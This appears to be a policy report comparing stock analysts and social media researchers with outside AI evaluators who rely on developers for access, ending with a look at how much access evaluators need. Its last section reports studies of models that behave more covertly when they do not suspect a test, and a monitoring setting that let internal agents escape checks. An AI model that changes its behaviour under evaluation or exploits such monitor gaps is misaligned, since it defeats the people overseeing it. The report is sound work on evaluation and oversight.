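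The rule covers disclosures to brokers and their analysts, investment advisers, fund managers, and shareholders who seem likely to trade on what they hear, but not disclosures to journalists. A company breaches it only if the information is nonpublic and "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Managers may share minor details privately, even if an analyst can combine them with other research to reach an important conclusion.

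The rule exempts people who owe the company a duty of confidence, such as its lawyers and bankers, and anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. Until 2010 it also exempted credit rating agencies, which assess companies' debts and often collect a fee from the companies they rate. The confidentiality exception would matter in a similar rule for AI developers, because evaluators with early access usually sign confidentiality agreements.

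If the speaker knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is material and nonpublic, the company must publish it at the same time as the speaker discloses it. If the disclosure is accidental, the company must publish the information promptly after a senior official learns of the disclosure, which means within 24 hours or by the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. It can do so by filing a form with the SEC or by another method that reaches the public broadly. Only the SEC can enforce the rule, so an analyst whom managers have denied access cannot sue under it.

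### What changed after 2000

Chen and Matsumoto found that before Regulation FD, but not after it, analysts who upgraded a stock had an advantage over those who downgraded it. This is the most direct evidence that managers had rewarded favourable analysts with private information and that a ban could stop them. However, the study covered about seven years before the rule and less than two after it, so it could have missed a smaller advantage that remained.

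Gintschel and Markov (2004) measured how far share prices moved when analysts published. If analysts had been passing on private tips, their reports should have moved prices less once the tips stopped. The average movement fell by 28%. A fall is what one would expect if the rule worked, but the technology boom was also ending, and investors may have had other reasons to pay less attention to analysts.

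Findings on accuracy are less consistent. Heflin and colleagues (2003) detected no reliable change in forecast accuracy soon after the rule, while Agrawal and colleagues (2006) found that forecasts became less accurate, especially early ones. In Lim's model, the ban would reduce accuracy because it leaves analysts with less information, even though they no longer gain from flattery.

A second reform makes the later evidence harder to interpret. In 2003 regulators reached the Global Settlement with the largest American securities firms, which they had accused of using slanted research to win investment-banking business. As Chen and Palmon explain, Regulation FD restricted what managers could tell analysts privately, while the settlement was meant to make analysts more independent of their employers' other business. If analysts became more willing to criticise companies in the mid-2000s, either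 reform could be the reason.

Private contact between analysts and managers continued. In *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research*, Green, Jame and colleagues (2014) studied conferences that brokers host to bring managers and investors together. A change in an analyst's recommendation moved a company's share price more when the analyst's broker had hosted that company. The effect was larger for brokers that hosted the company often, and it was strongest in the days after the conference. This timing suggests that the advantage came at least partly from meeting the managers, and not just from these brokers employing better analysts.

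Analysts gave a similar account in a survey that Brown, Call and colleagues (2013) sent to 3,341 of them. The version published in 2015 reported 365 responses and 18 interviews. Respondents rated private communication with management as more useful for their forecasts than their own primary research or the company's recent quarterly and annual reports, even though a rule meant to stop managers from privately telling them anything important had been in place for more than a decade. Some of the value may come from details managers are allowed to share, or from hearing how confidently a finance chief answers a question.

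Analysts in the survey also said that forecasts and recommendations well below the consensus often raised their credibility with investing clients. However, only 11% of those contacted replied, and analysts have an obvious reason to say their boldness is good for business.

### Favouritism in public

After Regulation FD took effect in 2000, managers could still choose whose questions to take on earnings calls, the conference calls in which they discuss results. Favouring some analysts in this way does not breach the regulation, because everyone can listen. But the analyst who asks a question chooses its subject, and can combine the answer with private research in a way that rivals cannot.

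*Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts During Earnings Conference Calls* (Mayew, 2008) examined call transcripts from after the rule took effect. Analysts with more favourable current recommendations were more likely to get to ask a question, and those who downgraded a company lost access relative to other analysts. Some of this could reflect the analysts' own choices, since one who thinks a company is hopeless may not try to ask a question, but the loss of access after a downgrade fits a penalty better than a lack of interest.

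Favourability is not the only factor in which analysts managers choose to take part in these calls. Flam, Green and colleagues (2023) found evidence that both managers' and analysts' choices affect how often ethnic minority analysts participate. They also describe access to management as one of the most highly valued services in the business, so the incentive behind Lim's model still exists.

Being called on early in earnings calls can help an analyst's career. *It's Showtime* (2015) followed analysts whose employers had closed, so they had not lost their jobs for poor work. Those who had tended to ask the first questions found new jobs faster. Other brokers seemed to value both their industry skills and their connections to managers, while investment funds hiring in-house analysts did not seem to value connections to a particular company. The early questioners also distorted their work more,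 with larger strategic gaps between their earnings forecasts and their recommendations.

Investors could lose money by trusting a conference call in which managers favored friendly analysts. *Casting Conference Calls* found that companies that disproportionately called on optimistic analysts later had worse earnings surprises and more often had to restate their accounts. Buying shares in companies that did not do this and betting against those that did earned up to 1.49% a month, or almost 18% a year, in the best-performing version of the strategy tested. The restatements suggest that managers with bad news to hide avoided the analysts most likely to ask about it, because they are hard to explain if managers were only choosing the most competent questioners.

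### Enforcing the rule

The SEC soon found it hard to prove what a manager had disclosed in conversation. Siebel Systems, a software company, paid $250,000 in 2002 to settle a claim that its chief executive had given an upbeat outlook at an invitation-only conference. In 2004 the SEC sued Siebel again, alleging that its finance chief had described business more positively at a private meeting and a dinner than the company had in public. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2005, finding that the private remarks matched the public ones in substance and that the SEC had scrutinised individual words too closely. The judge also worried that such enforcement could discourage companies from disclosing information.

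The SEC had clearer evidence against AT&T. In early 2016 the company expected its quarterly revenue to fall short of analysts' forecasts. According to the SEC, investor relations staff called analysts at about 20 firms and gave them internal figures on smartphone sales, and the analysts cut their forecasts until the average was just below the revenue AT&T later reported. The calls therefore helped produce a forecast AT&T could beat, which Ke and Yu had argued was what managers wanted. In December 2022 AT&T agreed to pay $6.25 million, a record for a Regulation FD case but a trivial sum for a company of its size. It did not admit the allegations.

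In both cases the SEC punished companies for telling analysts too much. Regulation FD still allows managers to refuse to meet an analyst who has recommended selling, provided they don't give other analysts material information.

The most recent SEC initiative that bears on analysts is a May 2026 proposal to let public companies file a report every six months instead of every quarter. Atkins (2026), the SEC's chairman, said in a statement that the proposal would not affect the frequency of earnings calls and earnings releases, which companies decide for themselves. If many companies did cut back on both, analysts would wait longer for published figures, and a conversation with a manager in the meantime would be more valuable.

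### How far the comparison with AI evaluators goes

Stock analysts and AI evaluators are most alike in their bargain with the organisation they study, which rations useful information. The analyst studies show that companies did this under ordinary commercial conditions and that the analysts who lost out would have had trouble proving it. They also show that what managers wanted depended on timing. AI developers may likewise mind criticism most in the week of a launch.

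METR's prominence may protect it, but it could also lead developers to court it more. Ke and Yu found that the analysts who followed the pattern managers liked were more experienced, worked for larger brokers and were more often stars in the *Institutional Investor* ranking. They explain this by saying that managers prefer to deal with analysts whom investors listen to. A famous evaluator's approval is likewise worth more to a developer.

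Ke and Yu also warn that studies of analysts who stayed in the profession for years will miss those who lost their jobs for being less accommodating. The record of AI evaluators who criticised developers and kept their access has the same gap, because evaluators who lost access early, or never got it, have published few reports.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to the number of evaluators and developers. In Ke and Yu's data, about 21 analysts followed the typical company, so a manager who cut one off still had about 20 others to deal with. The average analyst also followed about 14 companies and could annoy one manager without losing access to the rest. Only a few organisations test unreleased AI models in depth, and they depend on a few developers. If one evaluator softens its report on a dangerous capability, there may be nobody else with the access needed to contradict it.

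Clients can also check an analyst's accuracy. If an analyst forecasts earnings of 52 cents a share, the company reports the actual figure within months. This limits how far analysts can inflate forecasts to please managers, and in Lim's model it is the only limit. If an AI evaluator writes that a model is unlikely to deceive its users, neither the evaluator nor anyone else may ever learn whether that was true. Because the evaluator is less likely to be proved wrong, they could soften a report further than an analyst could inflate a forecast.

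Other differences suggest that the analyst evidence overstates the problem for AI evaluators. Many analysts worked for banks that wanted business from the companies they covered, which gave them a second reason to please managers. Ke and Yu found the same pattern at brokers with no investment-banking business, but those brokers still earned trading commissions. METR, by contrast, takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. Evaluators also tend to choose the work because they worry about AI, and many of their donors would be unhappy if they flattered a developer.

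Some of these differences would make the effect stronger among AI evaluators and others would make it weaker, so the size of the effect among analysts cannot simply be applied to AI. The one-point change in the risk of losing a job was measured in a crowded profession with regular scoring. The direction of the pressure is more likely to apply to AI, because it requires only that the developer's information is valuable and that the developer can choose who gets it.

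## What happened to researchers who depended on social media platforms for data

Researchers who study social media need to know what a platform shows to whom, and often only the platform has that information. Stock analysts, by comparison, had published accounts to work from. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research*, contrast social media with the food and drug industries, where academics can often produce their own data. Some social media researchers rely on tools that the platforms provide. Others use software to copy what appears on a page (scraping) or work jointly with the company. Platforms have found ways to control all three methods.

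### How platforms cut researchers off

New York University's Ad Observatory collected political ads from Facebook through a browser extension that volunteers installed. In October 2020 Facebook sent two of the researchers, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, a cease-and-desist letter, but it did not close their accounts until August 2021. According to The Independent, the researchers said Facebook closed the accounts hours after Edelson told the company about their work on disinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol.

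Facebook said it acted to protect privacy. In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, Clark (2021) wrote for the company that the project had scraped data without authorisation, and that Facebook had acted in line with an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. According to Gizmodo, the FTC publicly corrected the company's account. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had audited the project's handling of privacy. Mozilla's security chief wrote that Facebook's claims "simply do not hold water", as quoted in The Verge's *Facebook’s ban of third party researchers deeply concerning*.

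Facebook had objected to the scraping ten months earlier, so it didn't invent the objection to stop the January 6 work. But it had tolerated the scraping for those ten months, and it may have acted when it did because of the new topic. Outsiders have the same trouble judging the company's motive here as they do with OpenAI's removal of Nathan Labenz from its red team, because in both cases the company had a rule to enforce and a critic it might have been glad to lose.

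A week after the New York closures, the Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch announced that it had given up a study of Instagram, which Facebook owned. More than 1,500 people had installed the study's browser extension, according to Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook*. Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project breached Instagram's terms of service and raised privacy concerns, and that it would move to "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue and shut the project down on July 13, 2021. Facebook denied threatening a lawsuit and said it had repeatedly looked for ways to let the project continue, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

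This is a clear case of chilling, since AlgorithmWatch stopped collecting data for fear of a lawsuit that Facebook says it never threatened. However, AlgorithmWatch kept criticising Facebook loudly.

In July 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had criticised the platform for leaving up what the group considered disinformation. X alleged that the group had scraped data in breach of the platform's terms of service and had run a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024. Kolodny, in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*, quotes the judge's finding that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed, but no ruling appears to have been published, so the dismissal stands.

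The Knight First Amendment Institute's lawyers supported the nonprofit researchers whom X Corp. sued, arguing that companies should not be able to use breach-of-contract claims to punish criticism and collect damages for harm to their reputation (*Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*). The judge dismissed the suit, but the decision only partly helps future critics, because a small nonprofit still has to pay lawyers for months before it wins.

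Companies can avoid a confrontation by withdrawing a tool from everyone. CrowdTangle let researchers and journalists track how posts from public pages spread on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed it in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Meta said that CrowdTangle had given an incomplete picture of its platforms and that a newer tool, the Meta Content Library, offered more. Well before the closure, AlgorithmWatch had complained in *Facebook's gutting of CrowdTangle* that the company was running the tool down. *The Social Media Industry as a Commercial Determinant of Health* cites a former overseer of CrowdTangle who said Facebook didn't want outsiders to have data to "hold them accountable".

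The replacement contains data that CrowdTangle lacked, so Meta's reason has some merit. But researchers must apply to use it and cannot share the data they collect, so anyone who wants to check a published finding also needs Meta's permission. For example, readers who want the Facebook and Instagram data behind *Decriminalizing same-sex relationships and its impact on social media discussions in Asia*, a 2026 paper based on the library, have to apply to Meta.

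X achieved much the same result by charging for data. Twitter had long let academics collect posts through its programming interface (API), which lets software request data in bulk. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it announced the end of free access, which Musk said scammers and bot operators were abusing. The company later sold a "Pro" tier for $5,000 a month. X has defended its refusals to researchers on grounds of confidentiality, but Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) point out in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that data available to anyone who pays $5,000 a month can hardly be too sensitive for vetted academics.

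Even researchers who keep their access may receive bad data. Social Science One, a consortium at Harvard that Facebook co-founded, gave academics data on the links people shared. Facebook had left out American users whose political leaning it could not detect, who made up almost half of its users in the country. *Identifying and addressing data asymmetries so as to enable (better) science* reports that the flawed data had reached at least 110 researchers before the company admitted the error. Facebook called it a technical mistake, and there is no sign that it was anything else. The omission still did serious damage, because a study of how often Americans share political news, for instance, would have described a population far more partisan than the real one.

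These cases don't show how many researchers chose a safer topic or never started. *The Social Media Industry as a Commercial Determinant of Health* argues that Meta's power to withdraw tools "likely has a dampening effect" on what researchers study and publish. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect as economists measured the accuracy of analysts' forecasts.

### The 2020 election studies

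Meta offered far better terms to a group of academics who studied the effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the 17-member outside team. The founders of Social Science One had recommended Stroud and Tucker to Meta, and the two recruited colleagues from the same consortium, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*.

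The team ran experiments on the platforms themselves, which outsiders could not have done alone. In one, Facebook users saw posts in reverse chronological order instead of the order chosen by Facebook's algorithm. In another, users saw no reshared posts. These changes strongly affected what people saw and how much they engaged with it, but did not detectably shift their political attitudes. *Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers in July 2023. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024) reports a further experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the vote.

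Michael Wagner, a communication professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's independent rapporteur. He spent more than 500 hours in meetings and conducted 41 interviews with members of both teams. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the academics controlled the research design, the interpretation of the results and the framing of the papers. Meta could refuse a study that endangered users' privacy or broke a legal obligation. It also ruled out testing new features invented by the academics. They could compare Facebook's feed with a chronological one, but could not design and test a less polarising one.

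Meta held the data throughout. Its employees ran the analyses on raw user records, while the academics checked the code and sometimes watched over a shared screen. Academics who work with platforms often become temporary employees to get access to raw data. This team refused, and so saw less, because it wanted no financial tie to Meta. The company paid for the study but not for the academics' time.

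The other safeguards mostly concerned the results. The team preregistered its studies, filing its hypotheses and planned analyses in advance so that nobody could quietly drop a test that came out badly for Meta. The company had no right to approve the findings. The academics also hired their own press staff and refused to discuss their characterisation of the results with Meta's press staff. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta said the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence".

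Wagner was more critical. He found the studies rigorous and trustworthy, and he largely accepted that Meta had kept its promises, but he described the arrangement as "independence by permission". *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (Times Higher Education, 2023) also quotes his view that such independence "is not independent at all". He advised against using the project as a model.

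One of Wagner's reasons was that the academics did not always know what they could ask for. The lead researchers on one paper wanted data on who followed whom, and thought Meta had refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of them lamented the missing data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have used network data. Meta had supplied a different kind of network data for another paper. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. He could not tell whether this was an example of that or just a misunderstanding.

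Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and told Wagner that they expected these papers to show the smallest effects. Headlines then reported that Facebook might not be to blame for polarisation. The academics agreed to this order, and there was an innocent explanation for it, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. But it delayed a broader paper on what people see on Facebook.

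The academics did not seem afraid of Meta. When Meta wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, before the papers came out, Stroud and Tucker objected vehemently and Meta held it back. Clegg's eventual statement called the studies further evidence that Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation, an interpretation that *Science* and Wagner both rejected. Nothing in Wagner's account suggests that the academics softened their papers. Meta's influence came from its control over which experiments were possible, which data the academics knew about and which results the public heard first.

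### The emergency changes to the feed

A larger problem emerged in September 2024. Guess and colleagues had run the chronological feed experiment from September 24 to December 23, 2020, and found that the algorithmic feed showed people 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. But around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to its algorithm, which it called "break-glass" measures, partly to limit the spread of false voter fraud claims. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the paper had not reported these changes, which had made the algorithmic feed unusually free of misinformation during the experiment.

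Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta to estimate the effect and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% from election day until early March 2021. If the algorithmic feed showed 24% less untrustworthy content than usual for the whole experiment, a rough calculation suggests that the usual algorithmic feed would have shown about 22% less than the chronological one (0.591 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.78). If the drop applied only to the period after election day, a little over half of the experiment, the figure would be about 32%. In either case, the algorithm would still have reduced exposure to such content, but by much less than the published result.

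The calculation is only a rough estimate because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that the periods do not match exactly, and that a surge of election misinformation might have hidden an even larger drop. They cannot say how much each emergency change contributed to the drop because Meta has not published the exact timing and effects of most of them.

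The original authors had written that their results might have differed under another ranking system. After the challenge, they acknowledged that the emergency changes could have affected the results, according to Heiss and Freiling. The authors included Meta employees, but the company itself does not appear to have published a detailed rebuttal. *Science* printed the criticism alongside an editorial by its editors, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* extends the criticism to the project's other papers, arguing that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

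There is no evidence that Meta made the changes to improve the study's results, and reducing the visibility of false fraud claims during an election was arguably the responsible thing to do. But although the researchers had preregistered their methods, Meta could still change what they were measuring. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a platform that knew it was being studied could do this deliberately to improve its image.

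### How Article 40 works

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal claim to platform data. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates these services and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Article 40 creates separate routes to public and non-public data (Ohme and Seiling, 2026, *Finally, Access*).

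| | Public data: Article 40(12) | Non-public data: Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Researchers, including those at nonprofits, who are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep data secure | Researchers at a research organisation who meet the same conditions and commit to publishing their results free of charge |
| Who decides | The platform, under the Commission's supervision | The national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, in the country where the platform has its EU base |
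| What the platform may object to | The applicant or project does not meet the legal conditions | It does not have the data, or access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets |
| In effect | From August 2023 for the first designated platforms | From October 29, 2025 |

Both routes cover only research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, public health or children. Non-public data can include records of which posts people saw and how the platform moderated them. In the 2020 studies, only Meta's employees could handle this kind of information directly.

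A platform that receives a request for non-public data has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend it. A platform that does so must propose another way to supply what the research needs. Trade secrets remain a legitimate objection, but the regulator, no longer the company, decides whether the objection is sound. Before seeing any data, a vetted researcher must also promise to make the results public, whereas AI evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements.

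The route to non-public data opened slowly. The Commission published the detailed rules in July 2025, and in May 2026 it was still bringing platforms and regulators together to help launch the first requests. Getting an application approved can also be difficult. After their own request was rejected, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) published lessons for later applicants in *If at first you don't succeed*.

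### Enforcement since 2025

On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision finding a breach of the act. Of that, €40 million was for obstructing access to public data, and the rest was for X's paid verification badges and its archive of advertisements. According to Bekavac and Palmieri, X had defined eligible researchers too narrowly, handled applications badly, limited how much data researchers could collect and for how long, and banned independent scraping in its terms.

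In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix this. X agreed to screen applications faster, provide access free of charge and stop forbidding eligible researchers from scraping public data. It has six months to carry out the plan, followed by an outside audit, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weak audit measures, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points. X is also trying to overturn the fine, and the US government says it will join the case on X's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

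Researchers have also gone to court themselves. On February 17, 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, access to public data without quotas until the end of June, so that it could study risks to the Hungarian elections (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). The ruling is a promising precedent because a researcher with a deadline can't wait years for the Commission. But Peers cautions that the case law has not yet settled whether private parties can generally enforce the act.

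Progress against other platforms has been slower. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. TikTok replied that easing its safeguards could conflict with EU privacy law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta settled other parts of its case on November 30, 2026, with binding commitments on how users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions. The Commission did not mention researchers in its announcement.

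Approved researchers may still receive much less than users see. Bekavac and Palmieri used controlled accounts to record everything Instagram and TikTok recommended during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, then searched for the same posts in the platforms' official research tools. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35% of the posts. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules. Political posts became unavailable at roughly twice that rate. TikTok's tool also supplied only 32 of the 186 data fields its website sent to a browser. The missing fields included labels showing which posts the platform had moderated or demoted.

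A researcher using only the official tools would therefore tend to miss the removed posts, which matter most for studying harm, and would learn more about users' behaviour than about the platform's. Bekavac and Palmieri could measure the gap only because they had scraped their own comparison data, so X's promise to stop banning scraping by contract may be more valuable than its promise of free access, if X does not block scrapers by technical means.

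### Which lessons carry over to AI evaluators

The academics in the 2020 studies had stronger publishing rights than METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had to approve METR's text. But those rights did not give the academics control over what they could study. An AI evaluator with equally strong publishing rights could write whatever it liked about the model it received, but the developer could still keep it from testing the version or internal use that most worried the evaluator.

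The emergency changes to Facebook's feed have a close parallel in AI testing. A developer can have good reasons to update a safety filter or the model itself while an evaluator is working. Suppose an evaluator spends a week testing whether a model will help with cyberattacks, and the developer tightens the filter on the fourth day. The week's average refusal rate would describe neither the old system nor the new one. The evaluator would need a fixed version, or at least a dated list of changes. Registering the test plan in advance would not help.

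Meta's handling of the network data points to a weakness in questionnaires and interviews, which METR relies on for much of what it knows about developers' internal practices. Employees can answer every question honestly without mentioning a relevant dataset or incident that the evaluator didn't know to ask about. It might help to ask employees what else would change the evaluator's conclusions, but the answer would still depend on their goodwill.

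Social media researchers could also check the platforms' official data by recruiting volunteers or scraping what users saw. Evaluators of unreleased AI models have no equivalent check. Once a model is released, researchers can test the public product in a similar way, but they risk the account closures and lawsuits that safe-harbour proposals for AI testing are meant to prevent.

Article 40 shows that a legal right to access can take the final decision away from the company, but the company will then contest who qualifies and what counts as data. Casas, Dagher and O'Loughlin (2025) argue in *How do we get platforms to share data with independent researchers?* that platforms have strong incentives to comply only partly, even where the rules are agreed. The right to choose an auditor also matters. The act requires large platforms to undergo independent audits, and Bekavac and Palmieri report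 that X switched auditors after receiving the only critical report of the first round.

Article 40 is starting to cover AI companies. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and the resulting duties normally take effect four months later. Researchers will then be able to request data on the risks of ChatGPT as a service in the EU. But Article 40 was not written to let them experiment on a model before its release, and a legal right to do that would need other rules.

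AI developers have more reason than social media companies to keep working with critical testers. An evaluator who finds a way to steal data through a model gives the developer something to fix, whereas a study linking Facebook to polarisation mostly gives Meta a political problem. That may explain why METR was invited back after reporting cheating and weak monitoring. But the academics who stood up to Meta had university posts to return to and other subjects to study. An organisation that exists to test unreleased models would find it much harder to give up its access.

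## Deciding how much access is worth having

Evaluators can decline some of the access a developer offers. An evaluator who is allowed to see and do more usually finds more, but the developer then has more to withdraw, and more of the evidence is secret. The evaluator has to judge whether the extra findings are worth the extra dependence.

### What each level adds

Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of "appropriate" access under the EU code, AL1 to AL3. AL1 is based on black-box access, which lets an evaluator send prompts and read the replies, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access (AL2) adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access (AL3) lets the evaluator read and alter the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

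| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can newly find | What new hold the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early access | The public product | Faults that customers could also run into | Little beyond its terms of service |
| AL1 | Early queries, versions without safeguards, raw reasoning, basic facts about training; at least 20 business days | Dangerous abilities before release, including those that safeguards would hide | A secrecy agreement, control of the timetable, the ability to watch queries |
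| AL2 | Fine-tuning on its own data, output probabilities, safety filter responses, details of the developer's own test methods | Rare or suppressed behaviour, weak points in the filters | Filter details and methods that the evaluator cannot cite |
| AL3 | Activations, full internal test reports and transcripts; more than 20 business days | Hidden behaviour, deliberate underperformance, misleading internal results | Work on site or in a sealed environment, with evidence that stays there |

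Access to output probabilities helps evaluators detect rare dangerous behaviour. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 500 times will miss it about 61% of the time. With the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for it to appear.

Few evaluators get even full AL1 access, since none of the testing windows that miclchen collected clearly reached 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide AL2. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

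In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion about the whole company. A developer may run many models at once, so an auditor can be right about the flagship product and miss a riskier model that staff use internally. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rule out progressively more errors of this kind.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can detect | What it can still miss | What new hold the developer gains |
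|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment | The auditor takes most of its statements on trust |
| AAL-2 | Months | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | Staff time for interviews, internal records that the auditor may not cite |
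| AAL-3 | Years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | An auditor whose staff and plans depend on one long engagement |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps less than before, because inspectors arrive at short notice, probably with government backing |

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimated that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. They considered only AAL-1 achievable at the time, expected AAL-2 by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 with heavy investment. Their independence rules also become stricter as the audit deepens. From AAL-3, for example, someone other than the company must pay the auditor.

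Secrecy also limits who can check the work inside an evaluator. METR's confidentiality policy restricts information about an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved, who use a codename for it. A colleague who might have caught an error, or objected to a soft sentence, may never see the evidence. In *total research transparency would be nice*, a writer who had just run a months-long assessment of AI companies complains that evaluators must justify in advance every piece of information they want to share. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, citing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026).

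Working inside the company can also affect evaluators' careers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving evaluators roughly the access of an employee, usually in the developer's offices. To protect the developer, it suggests company-managed devices, supervision, lawyers' review of notes, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. These precautions are sensible, but an evaluator can still hope for a job with the developer, which is a reason not to annoy it. Brundage and colleagues would require a waiting period for moves between auditing and industry in either direction, which would weaken that incentive.

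### The case for depth

The strongest technical reason to accept these drawbacks is that models can increasingly tell when someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that a deceptive model with this ability could behave well in the test and badly afterwards. Evaluators who can read a model's reasoning will see any suspicion it writes down, but a model may suspect a test without writing so. When Anthropic examined the internals of its model Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken suspicion in 6.5% of cases, while the model voiced suspicion in 0.8%.

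Apollo Research also has evidence that a model can behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert action from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Apollo Research, which would benefit from the access it recommends, concludes that evaluators need to see activations, and that a developer that can suppress a model's suspicion during its own tests should let outsiders do the same. The argument for equal access is persuasive, because Anthropic's own staff produced the 6.5% figure and outsiders can't check it without the same tools. The argument for activations is somewhat weaker, because the o3 experiment required editing written reasoning, not seeing activations,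 and it doesn't show that unwritten suspicion affects behaviour as much as written suspicion.

Shallow access has already deprived the public of at least one assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it suspected a test. This was probably Apollo's decision not to assess Claude Opus 4.6, which was also partly due to lack of time.

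Some dangers lie outside the model. During METR's three weeks at Anthropic, its tester found that changing a single setting made the monitoring system misclassify the activity of internal agents, so it was much less likely to check them. According to Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedding, METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. By September 2026, Apollo Research was asking for more than white-box access to a finished model. It pointed out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

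### The case for distance

An evaluator that waits for a model's release and tests the public product doesn't need an agreement with the developer or the developer's approval of its report. Other researchers can repeat the test, which protects readers if the evaluator makes a mistake or holds back criticism. But if METR misreads an internal document at Anthropic, hardly anyone outside the company could notice.

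Outside researchers can partly study even a model's awareness of tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) provides an open method for measuring it in any model available through an ordinary API. This can show how well a model recognises tests, but probably not how often it recognised one without saying so during a particular safety evaluation, which is the gap that worries Apollo.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what extra access is worth. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of a model's interior each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The value of access depended heavily on the question:

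- To estimate how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access.
- To catch a developer that passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, access was decisive.
- To detect lies by four language models, the first internal layer that the auditor could see was crucial, but further layers added little. With kinds of lies that the auditor had not trained on, more access did not always help, while a larger auditor did.

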